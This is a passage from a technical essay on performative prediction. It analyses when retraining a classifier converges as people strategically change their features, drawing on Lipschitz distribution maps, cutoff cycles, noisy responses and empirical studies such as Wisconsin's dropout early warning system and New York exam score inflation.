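Jumps of this size do little harm if the lender's loss is strongly convex. The proof of the contraction theorem bounds the distance between two refitted models by β/γ times the W1 distance between their data. If W1 is at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ + κ, each round of retraining turns a distance d between two models into at most ρd + (β/γ)κ. When ρ is below 1, any two runs therefore end up within about

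(β/γ)κ/(1 − ρ)

of each other. With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.0005, this is about 0.0006. A stable model may not exist, but retraining stays in a very narrow range.

### A cost that vanishes at the starting point

All agents have the same reach when the cost depends only on the distance moved, but the cost can also depend on where the agent starts. Let ℓ(θ) be the lowest true feature from which an agent will still move to θ, so that c(ℓ(θ), θ) = 1. The share of agents who give up when the cutoff rises depends on how fast ℓ rises.

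Take a cost of the form C(w) − C(x) for an upward move, where C is an increasing function. Differentiating C(θ) − C(ℓ(θ)) = 1 gives

ℓ′(θ) = C′(θ)/C′(ℓ(θ)).

This is the marginal cost at the cutoff divided by the marginal cost at the starting point. Suppose this ratio is at most K, the density of true features is at most q, and no agent moves further than Δ. Raising the cutoff by δ then makes at most a fraction qKδ of agents give up, and each of them ends up at most Δ from where they would have been. At most a fraction qΔ of agents move to the new cutoff, and each of them shifts by at most δ. The map is therefore Lipschitz with constant (1 + K)qΔ. When the cost is proportional to distance, K is 1 and the constant is again 2qΔ.

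The bound fails if the marginal cost is zero at the starting point but not at the cutoff. The simplest case is C(x) = x², with true features uniform between 0 and 1. Moving from 0 to 0.1 costs 0.01, while moving from 0.9 to 1 costs 0.19. At a cutoff of 1, even an agent at 0 is just willing to move, so the whole population ends up at 1. At a cutoff of 1 + δ, the lowest agent who still moves is at

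ℓ = √((1 + δ)² − 1) = √(2δ + δ²).

For small δ this is about √(2δ), which rises infinitely fast at δ = 0. All the mass of D(1) is at the single point 1, so only one transport plan to D(1 + δ) exists. Its cost is

W1(D(1), D(1 + δ)) = ℓ(1 − δ) − δ²/2,

which is again about √(2δ). Raising the cutoff by 0.01 changes W1 by 0.14, or 14 times as much. Raising it by 0.0001 changes W1 by 0.014, or 141 times as much. The map is continuous, and even Hölder continuous with exponent ½, but not Lipschitz.

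Jagadeesan and colleagues use this cost in their Example 6 to argue that the Lipschitz condition is restrictive, but the example needs two corrections. First, it allows only cutoffs between 0 and 1. In that range the cost θ² − x² never exceeds 1, so everyone below the cutoff moves to it. Raising the cutoff by δ then shifts nobody by more than δ, so the map is Lipschitz with constant 1. The proof compares the cutoffs 1 and 1 + ε, but 1 + ε is outside the permitted range. Second, the example allows features from −10 to 10. With the cost |x² − w²|, a move from −1 to 1 would then have zero cost, although the paper requires costs to increase with distance.

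In a corrected version, features lie between 0 and 10, the true features are uniform between 0 and 1, the cost is |x² − w²|, and cutoffs range from 0 to 2. The distribution map is then not Lipschitz in W1.

The problem arises only for cutoffs just above 1. If the lender uses only cutoffs of at least 1.1, the ratio K is at most 2.4 and the map is Lipschitz.

The example follows from a more general lemma, by which the map isn't Lipschitz if the cost is at most k times the distance and the share of agents who give up grows faster than any multiple of δ. A short proof uses the test function |x − θ|. An agent who gives up had been moving at least about 1/k, and no other agent's change lowers the mean of the test function, so W1 is at least about 1/k times the share who give up. The map can also fail to be Lipschitz when the marginal cost is well behaved but the density of true features is unbounded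 at ℓ(θ).

### Two features with nearly equal weights

Now suppose agents have two features, x₁ and x₂, such as the number of open credit lines and the share of the credit limit in use. The lender accepts everyone whose score a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ reaches a cutoff b. Changing the features by s₁ and s₂ costs an agent (|s₁| + |s₂|)/Δ, with units chosen so that a one-unit change in either feature costs the same.

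An agent whose score is g below the cutoff can close the gap by changing the first feature by g/a₁ or the second by g/a₂. Splitting the change between them never makes the total change smaller than using only the feature with the larger weight. So if a₁ is slightly above 1 and a₂ slightly below it, every mover raises the first feature by about g. If the lender swaps the weights, every mover raises the second feature by about g. The two resulting positions differ by about g in each feature, so they are about √2 · g apart.

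Let M be the population average of g, counting agents who don't move as zero. The distributions on the two sides of the tie are about √2 · M apart in W1, however close the weights are to the tie. Pairing each agent with itself gives the upper bound, and the test function (x₁ − x₂)/√2 gives a matching lower bound. The map is therefore discontinuous at the tie.

If scores have a density of 0.01 per point and agents will close a gap of up to 5 points, then 5% of agents move and their average gap is 2.5 points. This makes M = 0.125, and the jump is about 0.18.

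If the true features have a density, none of the distributions in this example has an atom, because the movers land at different points along the line x₁ + x₂ = b. The uniform population with one feature was the opposite case, where every distribution had an atom and the map had no jump.

A Euclidean cost avoids the switch. If changing the features costs √(s₁² + s₂²)/Δ, the cheapest way to the boundary is perpendicular to it, and this direction turns gradually as the weights change. Suppose the weight vector always has length 1, the feature vectors have length at most B, and scores have density at most q. A change of η in the weights changes every agent's gap by at most Bη. Agents who move under both rules end up at most (B + Δ)η from where they were. At most a share 2qBη start or stop moving because their gap crosses Δ, and these agents shift by at most Δ. Agents whose gap crosses zero shift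 by at most Bη. Altogether, W1 changes by at most

(B + Δ + 2qBΔ)η,

so the map is Lipschitz in the weights.

### When agents have different costs

Costs that vary smoothly between agents can remove these failures, just as they removed the jump under proportional misreporting costs. If the applicants with a score of 40 have reaches spread evenly between 3 and 7, they give up one after another as the cutoff rises from 43 to 47. Likewise, applicants who differ in which feature is easier to change switch features at different weights.

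In the example with squared features, suppose the largest cost agents will accept is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5. At a cutoff of 1, the lowest true feature from which agents still move rises at an average rate of 1.4 as the cutoff increases, instead of infinitely fast.

In the one-feature examples, the distributions still have an atom at the cutoff, so differences in costs make the map smoother, but the distributions themselves are still not continuous.

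### Do decisions by threshold make the map discontinuous?

A cutoff can also change the data even when nobody manipulates anything. For example, a doctor who treats every patient above some predicted risk changes those patients' outcomes. Farina and Perdomo (2026) write in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that the distribution map is discontinuous whenever people choose actions by thresholding a prediction, and they cite examples from medicine, education and online search.

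We can test this with a school that tutors every student whose predicted chance of graduating, f_θ(x), is at most τ. Suppose tutoring changes a student's true chance by at most e. For a fixed θ, the graduation rate as a function of the prediction may well jump at τ. But replacing θ with θ′ affects only the students whose predictions cross τ. If no prediction changes by more than K‖θ − θ′‖, those students had predictions within that distance of τ. If predictions also have density at most q near τ, these students are at most a share 2qK‖θ − θ′‖ of the total. Their features stay the same, and their chance of graduating changes by at most e, so

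W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ 2qKe‖θ − θ′‖.

The map is therefore Lipschitz, although every D(θ) may contain a jump in the graduation rate at τ.

This argument fails when many people receive the same prediction. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, also by Farina and Perdomo, illustrates discontinuity with the earlier example, where the model is a single number and the outcome flips when that number passes ½. Everyone receives the same prediction in that example, so all the predictions cross the threshold at once.

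Even a richer family of models usually contains such a case. A logistic regression with an intercept predicts τ for everybody if its other weights are zero and the intercept is chosen to give τ. At that model the density q is infinite, and a tiny change in the intercept can change the decision for the whole population. If Θ includes this model, the map is discontinuous there, so the claim is literally true for many common choices of Θ. But a school with informative data is unlikely to deploy a model that gives every student the same prediction. If Θ contains only models that spread their predictions out, the bound above holds and thresholding alone doesn't make the map discontinuous.

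The algorithms that Farina and Perdomo propose don't depend on this claim, since they work for any distribution map.

### What the Wisconsin study found

Farina and Perdomo's education example comes from *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), which evaluates the state's Dropout Early Warning System. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction ran this system from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system estimated each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, then added and subtracted a margin of error of about 0.03 for nearly everyone. It labeled students high risk if the upper figure was below 0.785, low risk if the lower figure was above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise.

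The department recommended that schools help high-risk students first, but didn't require it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received. The threshold that set a student's label therefore only loosely determined what the school did.

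Perdomo, Britton and colleagues estimated the label's effect on graduation with a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just below a cutoff with people just above it and assumes they are otherwise alike. Among 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cutoff, a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6, p = 0.17). For a moderate label instead of a low one, the estimate is 2.2 points (interval −2.7 to 7.1, p = 0.38).

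So the study doesn't establish that the graduation rate jumps. A 75% interval for the high-risk label, from 0.8 to 8.7 points, excludes zero, but that is weak evidence. The estimate also depends on which students are compared. It rises to 5.7 points for students within 0.005 of the cutoff and falls to 2.4 points for those within 0.02, and both 95% intervals include zero. In a separate test, adding the system's scores and labels to the students' other data didn't improve forecasts of who would graduate. The study cautions that this may be because the predictions varied too little from year to year.

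*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* describes the study's result more strongly, as a discontinuous jump, and expresses it as an inequality in which students below the cutoff graduate much more often than students above it. Taken literally, the inequality is backwards, because nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk. It could hold only for students right at the cutoff, where the estimated difference is 4.8 points.

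Even if that difference is real, it doesn't make the distribution map jump. To support their comparison, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues checked how scores were distributed near the cutoff and found them roughly uniform, with no bunching. This implies that few students change labels when the model changes slightly. If a new model lowered every score by 0.01, about half of the 1,888 students near the cutoff would move from moderate to high risk. If that raised each one's chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, about 45 more would graduate, out of roughly 215,000 students in the four cohorts. W1 would change by about 0.0002, and a smaller shift in the scores would change it proportionally less.

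The study's proposed alternative, predicting dropout only from features of schools and districts, could cause larger jumps. All students in a district would then have the same score and cross the threshold together. If a district had 2% of the state's students and the extra help raised their graduation rate by 5 points, the map would jump by 0.001 in W1 when the district's score crossed the threshold, however small the change in the model.

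## Why retraining can cycle at a cutoff, and what noisy responses change

A Lipschitz distribution map guarantees convergence only when the loss is also smooth and strongly convex. A lender that only approves or rejects applicants may instead want to minimize its *error rate*, the share of applicants who are approved and then default or who are rejected but would have repaid. For a single applicant, this loss is either 0 or 1. It is a step function of the cutoff, so it isn't convex. It is also a step function of the score, so if the cutoff is 60 and an applicant who will default raises a presented score from 59.99 to 60, a correct rejection becomes an error. The loss isn't strongly convex for any positive γ or smooth for any finite β, so the contraction theorem doesn't apply however small ε is.

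### A cutoff that climbs and falls back

Suppose true scores are uniform between 0 and 100, an applicant with true score x repays with probability x%, and applicants have a reach of 5 points. Changing a score doesn't change the chance of repayment. Without manipulation, the best cutoff is 50. In each round the lender chooses the cutoff with the lowest error rate on the latest presented scores.

If everyone responds and the cutoff is 50, all applicants with true scores between 45 and 50 present a score of exactly 50. Only 47.5% of them repay, so the lender wants to reject this group while still accepting everyone above 50. Any cutoff above 50 does this better the closer it is to 50, so no best cutoff exists. If the lender can only use multiples of 0.1, the next cutoff is 50.1. The applicants just below it then move up to 50.1, and the lender raises the cutoff again.

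The cutoff stops rising at 52.5. Half of the applicants who move to 52.5 repay, so rejecting them no longer helps. Lowering the cutoff a little doesn't help either, because nobody presents a score between 47.5 and 52.5. A lender who keeps the current cutoff when there is a tie stays at 52.5.

Now suppose that 10% of applicants, spread evenly over all scores, never change their features. When the cutoff is 52.4, they are the only applicants left with scores between 50 and 52.4, and more than half of those in that range repay. Lowering the cutoff to 50 accepts them and changes no other decision, since the applicants who moved pass either way. The lender therefore goes back to 50, and the cutoff starts to climb again. Each cycle takes 25 rounds, and the cycle repeats forever.

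The distribution map is Lipschitz throughout. The earlier W1 calculation for cutoffs gives a constant of 0.09 when 90% of people respond, and would give 0.1 if everyone did. Retraining on such a map would converge very fast with a squared loss for which β = γ = 1.

### The general result

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove (Proposition 2) that this happens for any valid cost function and any continuous distribution of a single feature, as long as the chance of a good outcome rises strictly with the feature and passes 50% at some point, the break-even score, inside the range of cutoffs. A cutoff is *locally stable* if it is a local minimum or a stationary point of the error rate on the data it causes. This is weaker than performative stability, which requires a global minimum.

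Suppose a randomly chosen share p of agents never responds. Locally stable cutoffs exist if p is 0 or 1, but not if p is strictly between 0 and 1.

If p is between 0 and 1, a small change improves every cutoff:

- If the cutoff is at or below the break-even score, the agents who moved to it mostly have bad outcomes. Raising the cutoff slightly rejects them all.
- If the cutoff is above the break-even score, the region just below it contains only agents who never respond, and most of them have good outcomes. Lowering the cutoff slightly accepts some of them and affects nobody else.

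The error rate doesn't have a slope of zero at the cutoff in either case, so no cutoff is a stationary point.

If p = 0, the region below the cutoff is empty and the second argument fails. In the lending example, every cutoff from 52.5 upwards is then locally stable, and those up to 55 are also stable in the full sense. But at 60, a large reduction in the cutoff, to 50, would lower the error rate, because applicants with true scores between 50 and 55 can't reach 60 and visibly deserve approval.

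The proposition adds that retraining oscillates between the break-even score and a higher threshold. The proof shows the same pattern as the example, with a climb in the smallest possible steps followed by a single drop. With very fine steps, the top of the climb in the example is 50 + u, where

pu² + 10(1 − p)u = 25(1 − p).

This gives 52.49 for p = 1%, 52.43 for 10%, 52.07 for 50% and 51.20 for 90%. The height of the cycle therefore doesn't shrink to zero as p does. The cutoff settles when every applicant responds, but it swings over almost the full 2.5 points when 1% don't.

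Jagadeesan and colleagues simulated this with 100,000 agents. Half had good outcomes and half had bad outcomes, with features drawn from normal distributions around 1 and 0, respectively. Retraining converged when all agents responded exactly, but it oscillated substantially when 1% of them did not respond. The researchers also note that a linear cost and a uniform population make the distribution map Lipschitz in this setting, so a Lipschitz map alone doesn't guarantee that a stable classifier exists.

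### How much the cycle matters

The lender gains very little from the drop that keeps the cycle going. In the example with 10% of applicants not responding, the best change from a cutoff of 52.5 lowers the error rate by about 0.00006, or one fewer wrong decision in 16,000. A lender who changes the cutoff only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least 0.0001 raises it from 50 to 52.4 and then stops. Proposition 2 rules out exactly stable cutoffs, but some cutoffs can still be stable for practical purposes.

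An optimal cutoff also exists for every p. At a cutoff of 50 + u, with u between 0 and 5, the lender wrongly rejects non-responding applicants between 50 and 50 + u and wrongly accepts responding ones between 45 + u and 50. Together these raise the error rate above its value without manipulation by

(pu² + (1 − p)(5 − u)²)/10,000,

which is lowest at u = 5(1 − p). For p = 10% the optimal cutoff is 54.5, and the extra error is 0.0002. Retraining never reaches this cutoff. The cutoffs in its cycle have extra errors between 0.0007 and 0.0023.

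### Varied costs and approximate responses

As explained earlier, if every agent who responds is willing to move at least some minimum distance, approximate best responses and varied costs do not fill the region just below the cutoff. The argument of Proposition 2 then still applies.

Stability is even harder to achieve if some agents will move only tiny distances. The few who remain just below the cutoff have the same effect as agents who never respond. Most of those with scores above break-even have good outcomes, so the lender gains by lowering the cutoff to accept them. As a result, no cutoff is locally stable, even if p = 0.

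### How exactly do people respond?

The atom at the cutoff and the gap below it depend on agents who know the cutoff and can hit it exactly. New York's high school exit exams came closest to meeting this condition. Teachers graded exams from their own schools, knew the passing marks of 55 and 65, and could award extra points on open questions. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimate in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a cutoff, or about 6% of all tests. Andrews (2016) reports in *Stanford study reveals why teachers inflated test scores on New York exam* that students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

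In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring exams that had scored just below the cutoff, and manipulation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading.

Even before the reform, teachers left nearly 60% of the marginal scores unchanged. The inflation rate ranged from 24% at the 10th-percentile school to almost 60% at the 90th-percentile school. Inflation therefore reduced the number of scores below the cutoff, but many remained. This resembles the mixture in Proposition 2, in which some manipulators respond exactly and others not at all.

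The smooth scores after 2012 are weaker evidence of how students respond. Students still had strong reasons to pass, but Dee and colleagues note that only graders had the charts for converting raw points into final scores, so a student could hardly aim at exactly 65. The distribution would be smooth whether students worked towards an uncertain target or did not respond to the cutoff at all.

Restaurants on Yelp also have good reasons to cross a rounding threshold. *Learning from the Crowd* (Anderson and Magruder, 2012) finds that an extra half star makes restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often, and *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* estimates that a full extra star raises revenue by 5 to 9 percent. Despite these incentives, the density of ratings does not jump significantly at the thresholds. This could mean that few owners post fake reviews, or that those who do can't keep an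 average just above a threshold while genuine reviews keep arriving.

The smooth FICO distribution is even harder to interpret. Besides the differences between lenders, Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that interest rates can take many values, so a higher score may benefit an applicant even well away from any cutoff. If lenders' cutoffs were spread evenly between 600 and 640 and each applicant moved exactly to one lender's cutoff, the pooled scores would have no atom, even though every response was exact.

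A smooth distribution rules out a noticeable share of agents facing the same known cutoff and moving exactly to it, but we can't tell from it what they do instead. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if the original distribution has no atoms, any distribution map that leaves the share of good outcomes unchanged can result from some pattern of individual responses. Two types of response are enough, one for agents with good outcomes and one for the rest.

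Data on individuals could be more informative. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya with 1,557 people who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks the app set a challenge, offering up to 1,000 shillings for using the phone like a high earner. One version of the payment rule paid 0.625 US cents per outgoing call and 0.065 cents per text received, and deducted 0.395 cents per text sent. The table compares phone use in weeks with and without a challenge, with standard errors in brackets.

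| Weekly change | Participants who saw the rule | Participants who knew only the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | +11.8 (9.1) | −6.6 (9.9) |
| Texts sent | −15.7 (15.0) | +14.4 (16.4) |
| Texts received | −11.9 (18.8) | +12.0 (20.6) |

People who saw the rule changed their calls and outgoing texts in the rewarded direction, and people who knew only the goal changed both in the opposite direction. But no estimate is as large as twice its standard error.

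Jagadeesan and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that agents overshoot and undershoot a decision boundary even when they know the rule. The experiment can't show that, because the payment rose linearly with the score and there was no boundary to miss. The standard errors also measure uncertainty about average effects, and ordinary weekly variation in phone use would make them large even if everyone responded exactly. Björkegren and colleagues fit their data with a model that assumes exact best responses plus random weekly shocks.

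When the app paid for a single behaviour, the response could be very clear. For example, each extra cent per text raised the number of texts sent by about 25 a week. The experiment also supports the idea that some people can manipulate their behaviour more easily than others, since people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th. Retraining can also cycle without a cutoff. In a simulation with linear rewards by the same authors, refitting the rule on the previous period's data made it alternate between high and low weights on the behaviour that was easiest to manipulate.

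### Noisy response

Jagadeesan and colleagues model inexact behaviour by letting agents misjudge the rule. In their *noisy response* model, each agent best-responds to θ + ξ instead of θ. The error ξ is drawn independently for each agent from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ in every coordinate. It may represent a poor understanding of the rule or imperfect control over one's own features.

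Suppose an applicant has a true score of 58 and a reach of 5, and the cutoff is 60. If she believes the cutoff is 59, she moves to 59 and the lender rejects her. If she believes it is 62, she moves to 62, which is further than necessary. If she believes it is 64, she gives up, although she could have passed.

The noise affects the agents' targets, not their final positions. If it shifted agents after they had chosen their best response, some would end up moving farther than acceptance is worth to them.

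With one feature, the density of presented scores at a point w has two parts. One comes from applicants whose true score is w and who keep it, because they believe the cutoff is at or below w or out of reach. The other comes from applicants whose true scores are below w but within reach of it, and who believe the cutoff is w. If true scores are uniform between 0 and 100, the cutoff is 60 and σ = 2, the density is about 0.015 at 60 and 0.012 at 59, compared with 0.010 without manipulation. Exact responses would produce an atom of 5% at 60 and nothing just below it. Noise turns the atom into a low hump and fills the gap. As σ goes to zero, the distribution approaches the one for exact responses.

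### Why noise makes the map Lipschitz

Noise also makes the distribution map Lipschitz in total variation, the largest change in any event's probability. The map lacks this property when responses are exact. Raising a cutoff from 60 to 60.001 then moves the whole atom, so the probability of presenting exactly 60 drops from 5% to zero, even though the two distributions are only 0.0001 apart in W1.

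In the proof, an agent has true features x and outcome y, drawn from the population, and perceives a rule t, drawn independently of x and y from a normal distribution centred at θ. The agent presents r(x, t), the best response to t. The function r doesn't depend on θ, so changing θ to θ′ only moves the centre of t's distribution.

The presented data are a function of x, y and t, so the probability of any event in that data changes by at most the total variation between the two distributions of (x, y, t). Both distributions have the same population part, (x, y), which is independent of t, so this total variation is at most that between the two normal distributions of t.

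It remains to compare two normal distributions with the same σ whose centres are a distance d apart. Their densities are equal halfway between the centres, and the event with the largest difference in probability is landing on one particular side of the halfway plane. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, the total variation is

Φ(d/2σ) − Φ(−d/2σ) ≤ d/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4d/σ,

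because the slope of Φ never exceeds 1/√(2π). Rounding the constant up gives the bound in Lemma 11 of Jagadeesan and colleagues:

TV(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ‖θ − θ′‖/(2σ).

A bound in W1 follows if all presented features lie in a set of diameter R. Leave the mass that D(θ) and D(θ′) have in common where it is. Only the rest has to move, its total is at most ‖θ − θ′‖/(2σ), and no part of it has to travel further than R. (Outcomes don't depend on θ, so mass can always move between points with the same outcome.) Hence

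W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ (R/2σ)‖θ − θ′‖.

The map is ε-sensitive with ε = R/(2σ) for every cost function and every population, including those where exact responses made it jump.

### How much noise convergence needs

With a smooth, strongly convex loss, the contraction theorem now guarantees convergence if Rβ/(2σγ) is below 1, which means

σ > Rβ/(2γ).

If R = 10 and β = γ = 1, σ must exceed 5. With that much noise, if features run from 0 to 10 and the true cutoff is 5, almost a third of applicants would believe that the cutoff lies outside the range. The sharper constant 0.4 lowers the requirement only to about 4, so the result is still weak as a general guarantee.

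Much of this weakness comes from the diameter R. The bound allows mass to travel across the entire feature space, but no agent goes further than its reach Δ. With one feature, an agent with true feature x presents something between x and x + Δ under either cutoff. Applying the argument to each agent separately and then averaging replaces R with Δ:

W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ (Δ/2σ)|θ − θ′|.

With a reach of 0.5 on the same range from 0 to 10, σ only has to exceed 0.25.

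Retraining sometimes converges without noise. If no interval of length r contains more than a share qr of the true features, the exact-response map has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2qΔ. Under noisy response, D(θ) is an average of the exact-response distributions for the cutoffs θ + ξ, and averaging can't raise the constant. For a uniform population between 0 and 10 with a reach of 0.5, this bound is 0.1 for every σ, including zero.

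Noise matters more when many agents share the same true feature. In the earlier example, 3% of applicants had a score of 40 and a reach of 5, and the distribution jumped by 0.15 in W1 when the cutoff passed 45. If σ = 2, these applicants instead add at most 0.03 · 5/4 ≈ 0.04 to the Lipschitz constant.

### Noise and the error rate

The contraction theorem doesn't apply to the error rate even when σ is large, because the loss still isn't convex or continuous in the data. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove only that a locally stable cutoff exists. They assume that the error rate of a cutoff θ′ on D(θ) has a slope in θ′ that varies continuously with both θ and θ′. With one feature, this slope is the density of good outcomes at θ′ minus the density of bad ones, and noisy response makes both densities continuous.

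The existence proof uses small gradient steps instead of full retraining. Each step moves the cutoff against the slope and, if necessary, back into Θ. The step is a continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some cutoff unchanged. If that cutoff is in the interior of Θ, the slope there is zero. Mixing in agents who never respond keeps the slope continuous, provided the error rate without manipulation also has a continuous slope. Locally stable cutoffs therefore exist for every p, whereas with exact responses none exist when p is above zero.

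A slope of zero is a weak form of stability, since it also occurs at a local maximum of the error rate. Even from a local minimum, retraining may move the cutoff, because the lender looks for the lowest error rate of all cutoffs.

In the lending example, whether retraining converges depends on σ. If 10% of applicants again never respond and σ = 2, the only locally stable cutoff is about 51.54, which also has the lowest error rate when each cutoff is measured on the data it produces. Retraining from 50 gives cutoffs of 51.24, 51.49 and 51.54 and converges instead of entering the 25-round cycle.

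With σ = 0.05, the locally stable cutoff is 52.46. If a lender deploys it, a cutoff of 50 has an error rate about 0.00003 lower on the resulting data, so the lender retrains to 50. No cutoff is stable in the full sense, so retraining can't converge. Yet the Lipschitz constant in W1 is at most 0.09 for both values of σ.

In the simulation with 100,000 agents, Jagadeesan and colleagues used noise with a variance of 0.1, and the large oscillations subsided when some agents never responded. When all agents responded, retraining settled at a lower cutoff than with exact responses. Noise also lowers the stable cutoff in the lending example, from 52.5 without noise to 51.66 for σ = 2 and p = 0.

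## Other ways to state, weaken and estimate the condition

Noise smooths the distribution map by changing how agents behave. Researchers have also changed the condition itself, for example by comparing two models' predictions instead of their parameters.

### Why parameter distance suits neural networks badly

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, and its parameters are the weights on the connections. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights can move the parameter vector a long way without changing any prediction. The expected loss then has several minimisers far apart, so it can't be strongly convex and the retraining map G isn't well defined.

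Applicants rarely see a model's parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite a remark by Izzo and colleagues that people are unlikely to react to particular parameter values unless the population "consists mostly of data scientists".

Many common losses are convex in the prediction, however complicated the network is. The squared error ½(f(x) − y)², for instance, has curvature 1 in f(x). Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, build a convergence theorem on this fact. They let the data depend on the deployed prediction function f, and they write ‖f − f′‖ for the root mean square difference between two models' predictions on the population before any deployment. To compare distributions with densities p and q, they use the *χ² divergence*,

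χ²(P, Q) = ∫ (p − q)²/q.

Their theorem has four assumptions:

- χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε_χ‖f − f′‖² for all f and f′.
- The mean squared difference between two models' predictions before deployment is at most C times its value on any D(f).
- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the prediction.
- The slope of the loss in the prediction is at most M.

If every weighted average of two prediction functions in the model class also belongs to the class, one round of retraining multiplies ‖f − f′‖ by at most

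M√(Cε_χ)/γ,

and retraining converges when this factor is below 1.

The proof follows that of the contraction theorem up to the point where two gradients differ only because the data differ. Mofakhami and colleagues then use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which needs only M and the χ² divergence, instead of β and W1. A small χ² divergence means the same data points occur with slightly different frequencies, so it doesn't matter how sharply the network's predictions vary from one applicant to the next.

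The drawback is a much stricter condition on the population. If the 18,357 applicants in the earlier credit simulation all shift their features slightly, the old and new data points no longer coincide and χ² is infinite.

### The experiment with rejected applicants

Mofakhami and colleagues therefore simulate a different response. The model's output f(x) lies between 0 and 1 − δ, and the lender rejects an applicant with probability f(x) + δ. A rejected applicant draws new features at random from the original population. For this response, ε_χ and C both equal 1/δ. With squared loss, γ = 1 and M = 1 − δ, so the factor is (1 − δ)/δ, which is below 1 when δ is above 0.5.

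A network of fixed size doesn't meet the averaging requirement, since the average of two networks generally needs more hidden units. For such networks and squared loss, a second version of the theorem doubles the factor and guarantees only that retraining comes close to a stable model, with the gap depending on how well the network can approximate the best predictor. This version requires δ above about 0.67.

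The experiment used credit data with 11 features and a network with six hidden units. Rejected applicants exchanged only the features that are easy to manipulate. Retraining converged for both δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, as the theorem predicts.

These tests are mild, because at δ = 0.9 the lender rejects at least 90% of applicants whatever the model predicts, and the density of any set of features stays within 10% of its original value. The calculation of ε_χ also assumes that the chance of default given the features is fixed. If it were, a sufficiently flexible network would learn it in one round for every δ. In the simulation, however, rejected applicants keep their outcomes while their features change. This shifts the relationship between features and default, so the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.67 are only a rough guide.

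### Examples that meet one condition and fail the other

Mofakhami and colleagues show with an example that W1 can't simply replace χ² in their theorem. Suppose the model predicts (a/ε)x, where a lies between 1 and 3, and deploying it moves every applicant to x = εa. The loss is lowest when the prediction is 3.75, so the next parameter a′ must satisfy a′a = 3.75. A lender who starts at a = 1.5 therefore retrains to 2.5, then to 1.5, and so on forever. This happens however small ε is, even though the data move only ε in W1 for each unit change in a. The χ² divergence between two different point masses is infinite, so the example doesn't meet the theorem's χ² condition.

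This doesn't contradict the original theorem. A smaller ε makes the prediction steeper in x, so β grows in proportion to 1/ε. On the range of features applicants can reach, ρ is 14.25 for every ε.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose a model gives everyone the same forecast p = θ^(1/3), with θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 with probability 0.4 + 0.2p and 0 otherwise. The map isn't Lipschitz in θ near zero, and the squared error isn't convex in θ when the outcome is 0. But in terms of p, ε_χ is 1/6 and the other three constants are 1, so the factor is 0.41 and retraining converges. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 0.4, 0.48 and 0.496, approaching 0.5, and the same models' parameters are 0.064, 0.111 and 0.122, approaching 0.125.

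Changing the coordinates or distance can therefore make it possible to prove convergence where another choice would not, but it can't change which models retraining produces. No distance would make the first example a contraction, because a contraction would bring 1.5 and 2.5 closer together, and retraining only swaps them.

### Retraining on older data

To change the sequence of models, a lender has to change the retraining procedure. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, by Khorsandi and colleagues, first proves that a better analysis couldn't improve the guarantees for retraining on the latest data alone. Its example for the W1 condition works like the earlier one with outcome 1 + εθ.

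Their proof for the χ² condition uses an incorrect formula for the divergence between two normal distributions, but a simpler example gives the same conclusion. Let the outcome be −1 or +1 with mean kp, where the forecast p stays between −r and r. Under squared error, retraining multiplies p by k. The constants are ε_χ = k²/(1 − k²r²), M = 1 + r and C = γ = 1, so the guaranteed factor is

k(1 + r)/√(1 − k²r²).

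With k = 0.9 and r = 0.01 this is 0.909, and a smaller r brings it as close to 0.9 as we like.

Khorsandi and colleagues then study *affine risk minimizers*, which fit the next model to a weighted combination of all the datasets so far, with weights that add up to 1. This doesn't change which models are stable. If a lender has deployed the same θ in every round, all the datasets come from D(θ), and so does their weighted combination. The refit is then G(θ), which equals θ exactly when θ is stable.

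Their main positive result is about retraining on the average of the last two datasets, which they state converges whenever M√(Cε_χ)/γ is below 2/√3 ≈ 1.155, instead of 1. However, the proof contains an arithmetic error. Two steps of length m can move the model a distance of 2m, whose square is 4m², but the proof uses 2m². Correcting this removes the improvement.

The wider range also fails in the following example. Suppose a lender forecasts the mean outcomes of two equally large groups of applicants, where each applicant's outcome is −1 or +1. The forecasts form a vector (p₁, p₂), which the lender restricts to length at most 0.01. The groups' actual mean outcomes are this vector rotated by 30 degrees and lengthened by 10%. The factor is then about 1.11, and the only stable model is (0, 0). If the lender averages the last two datasets, the forecasts rotate by about 20 degrees and grow by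 about 5% per round until they reach the maximum length, and then they keep rotating at that length forever.

### When older data help

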